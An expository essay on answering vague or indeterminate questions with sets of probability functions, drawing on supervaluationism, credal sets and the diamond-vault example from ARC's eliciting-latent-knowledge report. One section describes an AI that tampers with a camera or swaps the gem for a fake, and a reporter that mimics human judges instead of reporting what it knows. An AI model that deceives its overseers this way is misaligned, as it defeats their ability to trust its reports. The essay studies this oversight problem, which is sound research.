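# Representing indeterminate questions with sets of probabilities

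## Indeterminate questions and why a single probability misreports them

A question is indeterminate when all the facts about the world, together with the meanings of its words, don't settle whether the answer is yes or no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives this riddle as an example: if you cut one head off a two-headed man, have you decapitated him? Someone who knew everything about the man and about English usage would still have no answer, because speakers have never had to choose between "remove a head" and "make headless". Such questions are a problem for people and machines that have to answer in probabilities, because the usual format, a single number between 0 and 1, is suited to questions that have an answer the speaker doesn't know. One proposal is to answer an indeterminate question with a set of probability functions instead, one for each acceptable way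 of making the words exact.

### Two answers of 50%

Someone tosses a fair coin and covers it with a hand. The sensible probability that it shows heads is 50%. Now suppose a man 1.8 metres tall stands in good light next to a measuring tape. Is he tall? A person who has to give a number may well say 50% again, and the two answers then look the same.

The first 50% expresses ignorance. The speaker doesn't know a fact about the world, and lifting the hand would reveal it. In the second case, the man's height is already in plain view. If he falls between the clear cases of "tall" and the clear cases of "not tall", looking more closely won't settle whether he is tall.

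Philosophers draw the distinction by asking whether further inquiry could settle the question. Suppose a boy looks neither clearly obese nor clearly not obese. His mother can calculate his body mass index and, if she is still unsure, check a weight-for-height chart, though the chart is also incomplete because it ignores the ratio of fat to muscle. If some further test would settle the matter, the boy is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a relative borderline case. The question has an answer, but the available methods fail to find it. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry could settle whether he is obese, in which case the question itself is incomplete. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the first official definition of this idea in a 1902 dictionary entry. He attributed the uncertainty to speakers' indeterminate habits of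 language and expressly ruled out the interpreter's ignorance as its source.

Ignorance is a reason to gather evidence, but only a decision about how to use words can settle an indeterminate question. If a forecaster gives many covered coins a 50% probability of heads, about half should turn out to show heads, and we can use a record of the tosses to tell whether the forecaster is badly off. We can't check the probability that a 1.8-metre man is tall in this way, because no later count will show how many such men turned out to be tall.

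It is easy to declare a question indeterminate too soon. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, though the question of where it begins can seem to have no answer. According to the same encyclopedia entry, many physicists stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold, or cold the absence of heat, after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as indeterminate. A claim that a question has no settled answer therefore needs its own defence. Otherwise, a system could use indeterminacy as an excuse whenever a question was hard.

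### Making vague words exact

The philosopher Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning and illustrates it with an invented predicate of numbers, "nice". Two rules give the word's whole meaning: a number above 15 is nice, and a number below 13 is not. The rules don't determine whether 13, 14 and 15 are nice. There is nothing further to discover about 14 that would settle whether it is nice. An additional rule could settle it, and Fine insists that such a rule extends the meaning of the word without changing it.

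A precisification is one way of making a vague expression exact, so that every case gets a yes or a no. "Nice means above 13" is a precisification of Fine's predicate, and so is "nice means above 14". Both are admissible, meaning that they preserve the clear cases and the logical links between words. "Nice means above 20" is inadmissible because it excludes 16, which is clearly nice. For real words, deciding which precisifications are admissible is much harder, and much depends on the decision.

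Vagueness in this sense differs from ambiguity, where a word has several complete meanings and the speaker can say which one he meant. Someone who says "child" can explain that he meant "offspring" of any age, but he can't make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, because that sharp concept was never one of its meanings.

Adding a third value, "indefinite", to true and false does not let us compute the value of every compound sentence from the values of its parts. Fine argues this with the example of a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but their conjunction is false, since nothing can be both. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" also joins two indefinite sentences, but it is indefinite, because it amounts to "the blob is pink".

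According to supervaluationism, the theory that Fine defends, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Every admissible way of drawing the line between pink and red puts the blob on one side only, so "pink and red" is false and "pink or red" is true, although neither colour sentence is true by itself. If the blob is also borderline small, "pink and small" is indefinite, since some precisifications make the blob both and others do not. The theory preserves classical logic, so "he is tall or he is not tall" is true of the man beside the tape.

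Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists supervaluationism among the most popular theories, along with the degree theory of truth and the epistemic theory, on which "tall" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. A defender of the epistemic theory would count both answers of 50% as ignorance. But someone who has to report probabilities can use supervaluationism's list of admissible precisifications without committing to its account of truth.

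### The diamond, the predictor and the reporter

How to answer in borderline cases has become a practical question in research on AI oversight. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety research organisation Alignment Research Center, describes a building that protects a diamond with too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, a trained model that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to human judges.

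Some sequences of actions look good on camera even though the diamond is gone. The actions might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. If the predictor forecasts that footage correctly, it presumably does so because its internal calculations represent the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting that information out. The obvious method is to train a reporter, a second component that shares the predictor's internal calculations, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

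Training can produce two kinds of reporter. A direct translator maps what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor keeps a record of what occupies each point in space, the translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and checks which human description ("in the vault", "in the robber's pack") fits its position. A human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, and answers as a person who saw them would. Both reporters give the same answers on examples that people label correctly, so the training score doesn't favour the translator. Where people make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it copies them. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, names the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language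 models across a range of oversight quality, uses the same two reporters to explain the problem.

In a borderline case, human terms may not determine the right translation, which is a problem even for a perfectly faithful translator. Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that they cannot specify precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why one should expect them to exist. They therefore restrict the task to a "narrow" version of the problem, limited to straightforward questions about the world. By their standard, a training method fails only if the reporter gives an unambiguously wrong answer although the model has knowledge that contradicts it. They count swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the original as a central example of theft, and replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years as a non-central one. They advise researchers to mostly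 ignore border cases like the second.

Christiano and colleagues discuss a few indeterminate questions, and they handle them by moving from the vague question to a related one that is clear. Suppose an AI system assembles a strawberry on a plate from scratch. They ask the reporter for a correct account of how the thing came to be there, but not for the right answer to "is that really a strawberry?", because it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count. Similarly, if someone replaces a chair piece by piece within a minute, it may be unclear whether it is the same chair, but "it looks the same because nothing has happened to it" is plainly false.

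They defend the restriction by arguing that the narrow version may be enough for safety, because once it is ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong and nobody needs a correct answer to the ambiguous question. This is a reasonable way to order a research programme, and it may be right about safety, but it depends on somebody noticing the ambiguity. An overseer (the person or body that relies on the reporter's answers) who asks a vague question and receives an ordinary-looking number has no cue to ask a clearer one.

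### One vault, three worlds

A small version of the vault example shows how a single probability obscures the ambiguity. Suppose the predictor's internal state leaves three possibilities open. In World 1, the diamond is intact in the vault. In World 2, it is gone. In World 3, the vault's machinery has crushed it to powder, which is still in the vault. The world distribution gives the probability of each of these fully described states, before anyone asks a question in vague words. The overseer then asks, "Is the diamond in the vault?"

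In World 3, the answer depends on how we interpret the question. On Reading A, the question is whether the diamond's material is in the vault, and on Reading B, it is whether an intact gem of that description is.

| World | Contents of the vault | Probability | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the gem, intact | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 2 | neither gem nor powder | 0.2 | no | no |
| 3 | the gem, as powder | 0.3 | yes | no |

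Both readings fit past usage, since people who ask about diamonds have rarely had to think about powder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that borderline cases are to be expected in unfamiliar situations, because speakers don't develop criteria for cases they see no need to decide. Its example is "same person", which might mean "same body" or "same memories". The two always go together in ordinary life, but they separate in John Locke's story of a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. The diamond example assumes that both readings are admissible. Someone who thinks that powder plainly is not a diamond will reject Reading A, and for that person the question is determinate and the answer is 0.5.

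On that assumption, the probability of Reading A is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, because it is true in Worlds 1 and 3. Reading B is true only in World 1, so its probability is 0.5. The report is the set {0.5, 0.8}.

A reporter who can give only one number might choose the midpoint, 0.65, which counts the powder as half a diamond (0.5 + 0.3/2). But 0.65 is not the probability of the claim on either reading. It is 0.15 too low for an overseer who had Reading A in mind and 0.15 too high for one who had Reading B in mind. Reporting only 0.8 or only 0.5 would give one of these overseers the right figure and the other a figure that is off by 0.3.

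A single probability can also be the same for two vaults that call for different responses. Suppose that in a second vault the gem is intact with probability 0.65 and gone with probability 0.35, with no chance of powder. Here 0.65 is exactly right on both readings, but it is also the number reported for the first vault. Opening the second vault will settle the question, while at the first there is a 30% chance that the overseer will find a heap of powder and be no nearer to a yes or a no. Sets of probabilities distinguish the two vaults, with {0.5, 0.8} for the first and {0.65} for the second.

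Sets of probabilities also distinguish the two answers of 50%. Every way of making "heads" exact gives the covered coin a probability of 0.5, so the report is {0.5}. The man beside the tape is tall on some admissible readings of "tall" and not on others. Since his height is known, each reading gives a probability of 1 or 0 and none gives 50%, so the report is {0, 1}.

Reporting a set of probabilities doesn't help against a human simulator, which could derive two numbers from misleading footage as easily as one. The set is what a faithful translator should output when the human words can be translated in more than one way.

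### Credal sets

Such an object is called a credal set, which is a set of probability functions used together to represent one state of belief or one report. Each function assigns a probability to every claim under discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each function is the opinion of one member. In the vault example, the committee has two members, who agree on the probability of each world and differ only over sentences that contain the disputed word, because they interpret that word differently.

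Three quantities summarise what a credal set implies for a given claim. The lower probability is the smallest value that any function in the set assigns to the claim, and the upper probability is the largest. (For infinite sets these become the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound.) The width is the upper probability minus the lower. For "the diamond is in the vault" they are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. The upper probability of a claim always equals 1 minus the lower probability of its negation. In this example, the two functions assign 0.2 and 0.5 to "the diamond is not in the vault", so the lower probability of the negation is 0.2, and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

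In this example the summaries match the supervaluationist verdicts. The lower probability, 0.5, is the probability of the world where the sentence is true on both readings. The upper probability, 0.8, is 1 minus the 0.2 probability of World 2, where the sentence is false on both. The width, 0.3, is the probability of World 3, where the readings disagree. The match is exact because, in these three worlds, Reading A gives yes wherever Reading B does.

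The summaries also omit which values for different claims come from the same function. The ranges are 0.5 to 0.8 for the claim and 0.2 to 0.5 for its negation. A reader needs to know that the functions obey the laws of probability to infer that each function giving the claim 0.8 gives its negation 0.2. For claims that are not each other's negations, the ranges do not determine which values go together.

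Credal sets were developed mainly to represent evidence that is thin, incomplete or in conflict, not vague words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities can't be compared in size; Isaac Levi, from the 1970s on, held that a definite number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence; and Peter Walley published a full statistical theory in 1991. The standard illustration is an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion, where the probability of drawing blue may lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Someone who counted the marbles could replace that range with a single number. In the vault example, by contrast, the world distribution is already exact, and the spread between 0.5 and 0.8 comes entirely from the vagueness of the word "diamond".

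## Building the set and stating it

The figures 0.8 and 0.5 for the vault came from a procedure that also works for other indeterminate questions. The procedure is to list the ways of reading the question, rule out those that the meanings of the words exclude, and calculate a probability on each remaining reading. This requires first assigning probabilities to the worlds, which must be described without the disputed word. Someone who described World 3 as "the diamond is damaged" would already have decided that powder is a diamond. For this reason, the philosopher Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, treats worlds as arrangements of particles and lets the readings determine which ordinary sentences are true in them.

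### From readings to numbers

A first list of readings for "Is the diamond in the vault?" might have five entries:

- Reading A: the diamond's material is in the vault.
- Reading B: an intact gem of that description is in the vault.
- Reading C: something in the vault looks like the diamond on camera.
- Reading D: there is carbon in the vault.
- Reading E: the diamond's material is in the vault as an intact gem or as fine powder, but not as coarse grains.

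The set has to exclude the last three readings. A glass fake would count as the diamond on Reading C and a pencil would on Reading D, but clearly neither is the diamond. Reading E counts fine powder as the diamond but not coarse grains, even though the grains are closer to an intact gem. Williams excludes readings of "red" for the same reason if they count a borderline patch as red but a redder patch as not red.

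Now write m(w) for the probability of world w. Write v_s(Q, w) for the answer to question Q in that world on reading s, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The probability of a yes on reading s is then

p_s(Q) = Σ_w m(w) · v_s(Q, w)

This is the total probability of the worlds in which the answer is yes on that reading. For the vault, it is 0.8 on Reading A and 0.5 on Reading B.

Williams states the same rule in words and applies it to the Cabinet, an imaginary machine devised by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha goes in, and the machine changes him so much that it is indeterminate whether he is the person who comes out, called Omega. Suppose Alpha is 50% confident that he will enter the Cabinet tomorrow morning and 50% confident that the whole thing was a bad dream, in which case he certainly survives. How confident should he be that he will be around tomorrow evening? On the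 reading where Omega is Alpha, the answer is 1, because he survives either way. On the other reading, the answer is 0.5, because he survives only if it was a dream.

A list of readings can also be infinite. Suppose a man's height is equally likely to fall anywhere between 170 and 190 centimetres, and "tall" may mean "above t" for any cut-off t from 175 to 185. The probability that he is tall is (190 − t)/20, which runs from 0.75 at the lowest cut-off to 0.25 at the highest. These readings are nested, because anyone who is tall by a higher cut-off is also tall by a lower one.

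### One reading for every question at once

A reading gives a word an exact meaning, and that word may appear in many questions. Suppose the overseer also asks whether the diamond is in the building. Suppose too that World 2, where the vault holds neither gem nor powder, divides into two cases with probability 0.1 each. In one, the intact gem is in another room of the building, and in the other it is outside the building. On Reading A, the diamond is in the vault with probability 0.8 and in the building with probability 0.9. On Reading B, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6.

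A reporter that used Reading A for the question about the vault and Reading B for the question about the building would give 0.8 for the vault and 0.6 for the building. But the diamond can't be more likely to be in the vault than in the building, since anything in the vault is also in the building. The error comes from World 3, where the reporter counts the powder as the diamond for one question but not for the other. These answers break the rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* calls monotonicity, under which X should get at least as high a degree of belief as Y if X is true whenever Y is.

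Two separate ranges, 0.5 to 0.8 for the vault and 0.6 to 0.9 for the building, leave out how the two probabilities are connected. Suppose the overseer wants to know the probability that the diamond is in the building but outside the vault. The ranges, even combined with the rule that the vault is in the building, imply only that this probability is between 0 and 0.4. With the two functions, the overseer can subtract the vault's probability from the building's within each reading and get exactly 0.1 both times.

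Links between different words restrict the list in the same way. Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, discuss Timothy Williamson's example of a man drifting off to sleep. Suppose one acceptable line between waking and sleeping falls at 23:10 and another at 23:14. At 23:12, he is asleep by the first line and awake by the second. Choosing the lines for "awake" and "asleep" separately would give four combinations, including one on which he is both awake and asleep and one on which he is neither. Only the two combinations that use the same line for both words are admissible. A question with several vague words can therefore have far fewer readings than the product of the numbers of readings for each word.

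### Keeping ignorance apart

The calculation so far assumes a single world distribution. Often the evidence doesn't fix one, for instance when two accounts of how a sensor fails fit the data equally well. Suppose the first account gives the same distribution for the vault as before (intact 0.5, gone 0.2, powder 0.3), and the second gives intact 0.3, gone 0.5 and powder 0.2. Applying the formula to each combination of reading and distribution gives a table.

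| | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading A (material) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Reading B (intact gem) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The probabilities vary along a row because of ignorance about the sensor, and down a column because the word "diamond" has more than one reading. If the overseer settles on Reading B, the probability still ranges from 0.3 to 0.5. If someone instead establishes that Distribution 1 is right, the readings still give 0.5 and 0.8.

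Merging the table into one interval, 0.3 to 0.8, hides which of these steps would help. The same interval fits a vault with no chance of powder, where the gem is intact with probability 0.8 on one account of the sensor and 0.3 on the other, so defining "diamond" would not narrow it. It also fits a vault with a known distribution of intact 0.3, gone 0.2 and powder 0.5. In that case the two readings of "diamond" give 0.8 and 0.3, and better sensor data would not narrow the interval. Even the plain set {0.3, 0.5, 0.8} loses information, because the 0.5 in the first table comes from two different combinations of reading and distribution.

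A forecasting experiment shows why the mix-up could do harm. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, asked 350 people in the United States 30 questions about future events, such as whether Egypt would release some detained journalists by a given date. Each person gave a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess. Lyon then compared a plain average of the best guesses with an average that weighted each guess by 1 minus the width of that person's range. The weighted average scored 7.64% better on a squared-error measure (95% confidence interval 4.20 to 11.07). The gain is modest and comes from one experiment, but it makes sense if people with more specific evidence give narrower ranges.

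All of those questions were going to have an answer. If only one person had been inside the vault and seen the powder, the same weighting would ignore that person's answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" Their probabilities on the two readings are 1 and 0, so the width is 1 and the weight is 1 − 1 = 0.

Philosophers have proposed a two-layer format that can represent the table. Bowen (2023), in *Indeterminacy and Imprecise Credences*, represents determinate attitudes by a set of probability functions and indeterminate attitudes by a set of such sets. For the vault, each row would become one inner set, {0.8, 0.5} for Reading A and {0.5, 0.3} for Reading B, and the outer set would contain both. Bowen treats each inner set, taken as a whole, as expressing a determinate attitude and as one permissible way of making the indeterminate attitude precise. She claims only that a rational person may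 respond to indeterminacy in this way, not that everyone must. Mahtani (2018), in *The dispositional account of credence*, also models a person's state with a set of sets, but she uses it to capture how the person would be disposed to choose, so her account is a precedent only for the format.

The sets {0.8, 0.5} and {0.5, 0.3} don't show which entries belong to the same distribution, so two layers of bare numbers would still need the labels that the table already has.

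### Shorter ways to state the result

The fullest report names each reading and gives its whole probability function, or at least its values for all the questions the overseer has asked. It is also the longest, and the overseer has to understand each reading to use it. Each of the several ways to shorten it loses something. The shorter versions are easiest to compare using a single world distribution.

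An interval gives only the lower and upper probability, here 0.5 and 0.8. It is a good summary for one question with nested readings, as long as the overseer knows that the spread comes from the wording. It doesn't show which reading gives which end, or whether other readings fall in between. The vault question has no readings in between, while the cut-offs for the man's height fill the whole range.

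The convex hull of a set consists of the original functions and all their weighted averages. For the vault, these averages give the claim a probability of 0.5 + 0.3λ, where λ is the weight on Reading A and ranges from 0 to 1. Many theories of credal sets require the hull, and there is a reason to include the averages when the set represents ignorance. Lyon considers an urn with an unknown number of blue balls. Someone may have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to put in 30 or 31, so a probability halfway between the probabilities for those two numbers is also compatible with the evidence.

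The same justification doesn't work for readings, because tossing a coin between "material" and "intact gem" doesn't produce a third possible meaning of "diamond". The hull nevertheless contains a function that gives the powder in World 3 a probability of 0.5 of being a diamond. Williams calls it "utterly ad hoc" to insist on including the averages when the set comes from indeterminacy, and adding them can change which actions the set permits. A sensible rule for the two-layer table is to allow averages of the distributions but not of the readings.

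You could not tell from a bettor's prices whether the averages are in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains lower probabilities as the highest prices someone would pay for a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true, and notes that several distinct sets can produce the same prices. The pair of functions for the vault and its hull are an example. Both have the same smallest and largest values, since an average never lies outside the numbers that go into it.

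The midpoint, 0.65, simplifies the set most, by reducing it to a single average. Williams (2011), in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, shows what someone who reports such an average is assuming. A bag contains a coloured patch, which is clearly red with probability 0.5 and borderline red with probability 0.5. The probability that the patch is red is 1 if the borderline shade counts as red and 0.5 if it doesn't. To get the midpoint, 0.75, one has to give the borderline shade a 50% chance of being red, which adds 0.25 to the 0.5 for the clear case. That would be reasonable if there were a hidden fact about whether the shade is red, but according to Williams, there is no such fact to be uncertain about.

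Averaging is correct if the overseer has already settled on one of the two readings and the reporter is uncertain which. The uncertainty is then about a fact, the overseer's intended meaning, so the reporter can assign a probability to each reading. The average is the probability that the claim is true in the sense the overseer intended, though it would still be better to ask the overseer which reading they meant.

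Iacona and Iaquinto defend a more careful kind of average. They let readings be admissible to different degrees, with weights that add up to 1, and define a sentence's degree of truth as the total weight of the readings on which it is true. If Reading A has weight 0.9, "the diamond is in the vault" is true to degree 0.9 in World 3, and its expected degree of truth over all three worlds is 0.5 + 0.3·0.9 = 0.77. These degrees obey the laws of probability, so "he is awake and he is asleep" has degree 0 whatever the weights are.

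The proposal is coherent, but it needs weights, and past usage of "diamond" gives little basis for choosing between 0.9 and 0.6 for Reading A. Readers may also mistake an expected degree of truth of 0.77 for a 77% chance that the vault will turn out to contain the diamond, because the two look the same on the page. Anyone who has good grounds for weights can print them beside the readings instead of using them to merge the answers.

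A report can also divide up the worlds without listing the readings. In the first vault, the answer is yes on every reading with probability 0.5 (the yes mass), no on every reading with probability 0.2 (the no mass), and different on different readings with probability 0.3 (the indeterminate mass). On a view that Williams associates with Hartry Field, belief aims at determinate truth, so the yes mass alone would be the right degree of belief. Stating all three masses shows directly how likely it is that the facts won't settle the question.

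### When readings cross

In the first vault, the interval and the masses carry the same information only because the two readings are nested. Suppose that in a new vault, the predictor also leaves open the possibility that someone has replaced the diamond with a perfect copy.

| Contents of the vault | Probability | Reading A (material) | Reading B (intact gem of that description) |
|---|---|---|---|
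| the gem, intact | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| nothing | 0.1 | no | no |
| the gem, as powder | 0.2 | yes | no |
| a perfect copy | 0.2 | no | yes |

The powder now counts only on Reading A, and the copy counts only on Reading B. Both readings give 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the interval shrinks to a single point, even though the vault's contents have a 0.4 probability of leaving the question unsettled. An overseer who measured indeterminacy by the interval's width would conclude that there is none.

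| Way of stating the result | First vault | Vault with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled values | A: 0.8, B: 0.5 | A: 0.7, B: 0.7 |
| Interval | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.7 |
| Convex hull | everything from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Midpoint | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| Masses (yes / no / indeterminate) | 0.5 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.1 / 0.4 |

In general,

yes mass ≤ lower probability ≤ upper probability ≤ 1 − no mass

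A world in the yes mass adds its probability to the total on every reading, so no total can fall below the yes mass. A world in the no mass never adds anything, so no total can exceed 1 minus the no mass. For the vault with the copy, the four numbers are 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. The interval's width can therefore be smaller than the indeterminate mass but never larger. A wide interval from a single world distribution establishes that there is indeterminacy, but a narrow one neither establishes indeterminacy nor rules it out.

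Even the labelled values are not enough to work out the three masses here if they cover only the one question, because both are 0.7. The full functions differ on other claims. Reading A gives "the diamond is in the vault, and what the vault holds is powder" a value of 0.2, and Reading B gives it 0. For the matching claim about the copy, the values are 0 and 0.2. Anyone who has the full functions can work out the masses by going through the worlds in this way.

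The reverse isn't possible. Consider a third vault with the gem intact at 0.5, nothing at 0.1 and powder at 0.4. Its masses are again 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, but Reading A gives 0.9 and Reading B gives 0.5. An overseer choosing between the readings needs to know that the choice matters a great deal in this vault and not at all in the vault with the copy. A short report should ideally give both the masses and the labelled values.

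One might object that the crossing case depends on a badly chosen list, because the list omits the most natural meaning of "the diamond is in the vault", which is that the original gem is there and intact. This stricter reading has probability 0.5, and adding it makes the values run from 0.5 to 0.7. If we also add a lax reading, on which either the original material or a perfect copy counts, the values run from 0.5 to 0.9. The width is then 0.4, the same as the indeterminate mass. So a reporter can sometimes repair the interval by including the strictest and the laxest combination of its readings.

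That repair isn't always available. Williams imagines a word "hails" that is indeterminate between "heads" and "tails". The probability that a fair coin will land hails is 0.5 on both readings. The strict combination would require the coin to land both heads and tails, the lax one would be satisfied however it landed, and "hails" could mean neither. The interval is 0.5 to 0.5, but the indeterminate mass is 1 because the question has no settled answer in any world. A reporter that gave only the interval would give the same answer for "hails" as for "heads".

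### Sharp edges

The procedure depends on separating admissible readings from inadmissible ones, and "admissible" is imprecise. *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness* (Rinard 2017) raises a closely related objection to using sets of probabilities to describe what people believe. Any single number for your confidence that you will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow would be arbitrary. Giving a range, the usual remedy, doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because the range has to end somewhere, and 0.0001 is as arbitrary an endpoint as 0.00009 or 0.000121.

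The same objection applies to readings. The set of cut-offs is meant to reflect the fact that "tall" has no sharp boundary, but the set itself has a sharp boundary at each end. For the man of unknown height, cut-offs from 175 to 185 centimetres gave probabilities from 0.25 to 0.75. Nothing in how people use "tall" makes 175 admissible and 174.9 inadmissible, yet lowering the minimum cut-off to 174 raises the top of the range to 0.8.

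Rinard argues that adding borderline cases of "admissible", then borderline cases of those, and so on without end, still leaves a sharp line between the heights that are tall without being borderline at any level and all the others. Degrees of truth also leave a sharp line, at the point where the degree first drops below 1. She concludes that the only way to avoid such lines is to deny that every case can be classified either as one where the word applies as truly as possible or as one where it doesn't. She acknowledges that this means giving up classical logic, and she leaves the replacement to later work. Giving it up would be a serious problem here, since the formula requires a plain 1 or 0 in every world on every reading.

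Her other suggestion is much less demanding. On what she calls the minimal interpretation, a range only rules out the numbers outside it, so many ranges can be accurate at once and none has to be uniquely right. In the tall man example, "between 0.2 and 0.8" is accurate if every admissible cut-off lies between 174 and 186. "Between 0.1 and 0.9" is then also accurate, but less informative. However, "between 0 and 1" is always accurate, so a reporter could give an accurate range that is useless.

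An inner range would prevent this. If cut-offs from 177 to 183 are clearly admissible, the values span at least 0.35 to 0.65. The overseer then knows that the full range includes this span and stays between 0.2 and 0.8, without anyone having to find its exact edges.

Lyon accepts that sets have exact edges which our opinions lack, but replies that a set is a model and can be a good one without being perfect. He quotes David Christensen's comparison with Lake Champlain. The lake has no exact southernmost point, but describing it as stretching from one exact latitude to another is still much better than giving a single latitude somewhere in the middle. Patrick Maher objected that some opinions, such as those about whether there is intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy, are much vaguer than the shore of a lake. Lyon grants the example but answers that Christensen said ranges may be very accurate,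 not that they always are.

For the harder cases, Lyon offers fuzzy credal sets, in which each probability function belongs to the set to some degree between 0 and 1. He represents his own opinion about rain as a smooth curve that peaks at 0.8 and falls on both sides, so membership has no sharp cutoff. The curve's height at a given number is its degree of membership, not the probability that it is the right number, so the curve doesn't justify averaging. Lyon admits that the curve is arbitrary too, since he couldn't defend setting its shape parameter to 6 rather than 6.1.

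Fuzzy membership can soften the edges for "tall" in the same way, with full membership for a cut-off of 180 cm and less for cut-offs further away. If membership falls to zero at some cut-off, Rinard can ask why it does so there. If it never reaches zero, then "everyone above one metre is tall" belongs to the set to some small degree, although clear cases rule it out. The fuzzy set is still an improvement where readings differ gradually, because a small error about the edge then affects only readings with low membership.

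In *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, Mahtani instead treats the word "credence" itself as vague, like "resting heart rate", which nobody can state to three decimal places although it is certainly above 20 beats a minute. She applies supervaluationism to sentences containing the word and argues that this, unlike a fixed set of functions, accommodates vagueness about the boundaries. Her account concerns what we say about people's beliefs, so a reporter would still have to decide which readings to list.

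How much the edges matter depends on the question. For the tall man, moving a cut-off by one centimetre moves the end of the range by only 0.05, and a note saying so would satisfy most overseers. For the diamond, the readings are few and far apart. Admitting Reading A raises the upper probability for the first vault from 0.5 to 0.8, and neither a smooth curve nor a slightly wider interval makes that difference small. If the 0.8 is labelled "material, in any form", an overseer can at least reject that reading and cross out the number.

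## Choosing between a set and its rivals

Suppose someone opens the first vault and finds a heap of diamond powder. World 3 now has probability 1, and there is nothing left to learn about what the vault contains. The procedure for building a set gives "the diamond is in the vault" probability 1 on Reading A (the diamond's material) and 0 on Reading B (an intact gem). Philosophers have proposed other answers, and they disagree about what a reasonable person would believe here as well as how to represent that belief.

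*Indeterminacy and Triviality*, a paper on rational belief in indeterminate claims, asks the same question about a woman named Frida. Someone who is certain that Frida is neither determinately tall nor determinately not tall might reject "Frida is tall", suspend judgement, or believe it to a middling degree. According to Williams, there is little consensus even about cases as simple as this. For the powder, the main answers give these values:

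| Answer | "The diamond is in the vault" | "It is not in the vault" | "It is in the vault or it is not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set, with one value for each reading | 1 on A, 0 on B | 0 on A, 1 on B | 1 on both |
| Belief only in what is settled | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected degree of truth, if powder is half a diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary probability about a hidden fact | some number p | 1 − p | 1 |
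| Average of the readings, with weight w on A | w | 1 − w | 1 |

### One belief for each reading

The argument for a set starts from the ordinary rule that we should believe what is true and not what is false. In *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, Williams applies this rule to a borderline red patch. On a reading where the patch is red, you ideally ought to believe that it is red, and on a reading where it isn't, you ought not to. For the powder, the ideal degree of belief is therefore 1 on Reading A and 0 on Reading B. If nothing settles which reading is right, nothing settles which degree of belief is ideal, and the set {0, 1} represents this indeterminacy.

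Williams (2012), in *Indeterminacy and normative silence*, proposes a more permissive view. He characterises indeterminacy by "alethic normative silence", which means roughly that the rules tying belief to truth give no instruction. He uses this to explain why people react so differently to indeterminate claims, and why theorists disagree about the proper reaction to borderline cases. If he is right, {0, 1} is a reasonable response to the powder, but the rule about truth doesn't require it.

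Bowen builds on this proposal with a narrower view that she calls modest pluralism. She holds that a rational person may take any of several attitudes to an indeterminate claim, but that logic limits the choice to sets of probability functions and sets of such sets. Every probability function gives "the diamond is in the vault or it is not" a value of 1, and the values it gives to the two halves add up to 1. Her view therefore allows {0, 1} but rules out believing neither half.

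A bare set loses information in cases that come in degrees. Williams (2010), in *Degree supervaluational logic*, describes Harry, a borderline bald man who is still losing his hair. Many people feel that their confidence that he is bald should rise smoothly as he loses hair. The bare set stays at {0, 1} throughout, because he remains bald on some readings and not on others. Labels restore some of the lost information. Every cut-off that counts Harry as bald this year will still do so next year, and further cut-offs will join them, so a reader of the labelled set can tell that he is getting closer to clear baldness, but not by how much.

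### Believing neither answer

Someone who knows about the powder might decline to believe either that the diamond is in the vault or that it isn't. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, gives this attitude a mathematical form. Write D(Q) for "it is determinately the case that Q". Field starts with an ordinary probability function P that covers sentences of this kind, and defines the degree of belief in Q as

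Bel(Q) = P(D(Q))

A claim can be determinately true, determinately false or neither, and these three probabilities add up to 1. It follows that

Bel(Q) + Bel(not Q) = 1 − P(it is indeterminate whether Q)

For the powder, the last probability is 1, so both degrees of belief are 0. But "Q or not Q" is a truth of classical logic, and therefore determinately true, so it gets a degree of belief of 1 even though neither part gets any. If someone is sure that a question has a settled answer, the two degrees of belief add up to 1 as usual, so ordinary probability is a special case of Field's theory.

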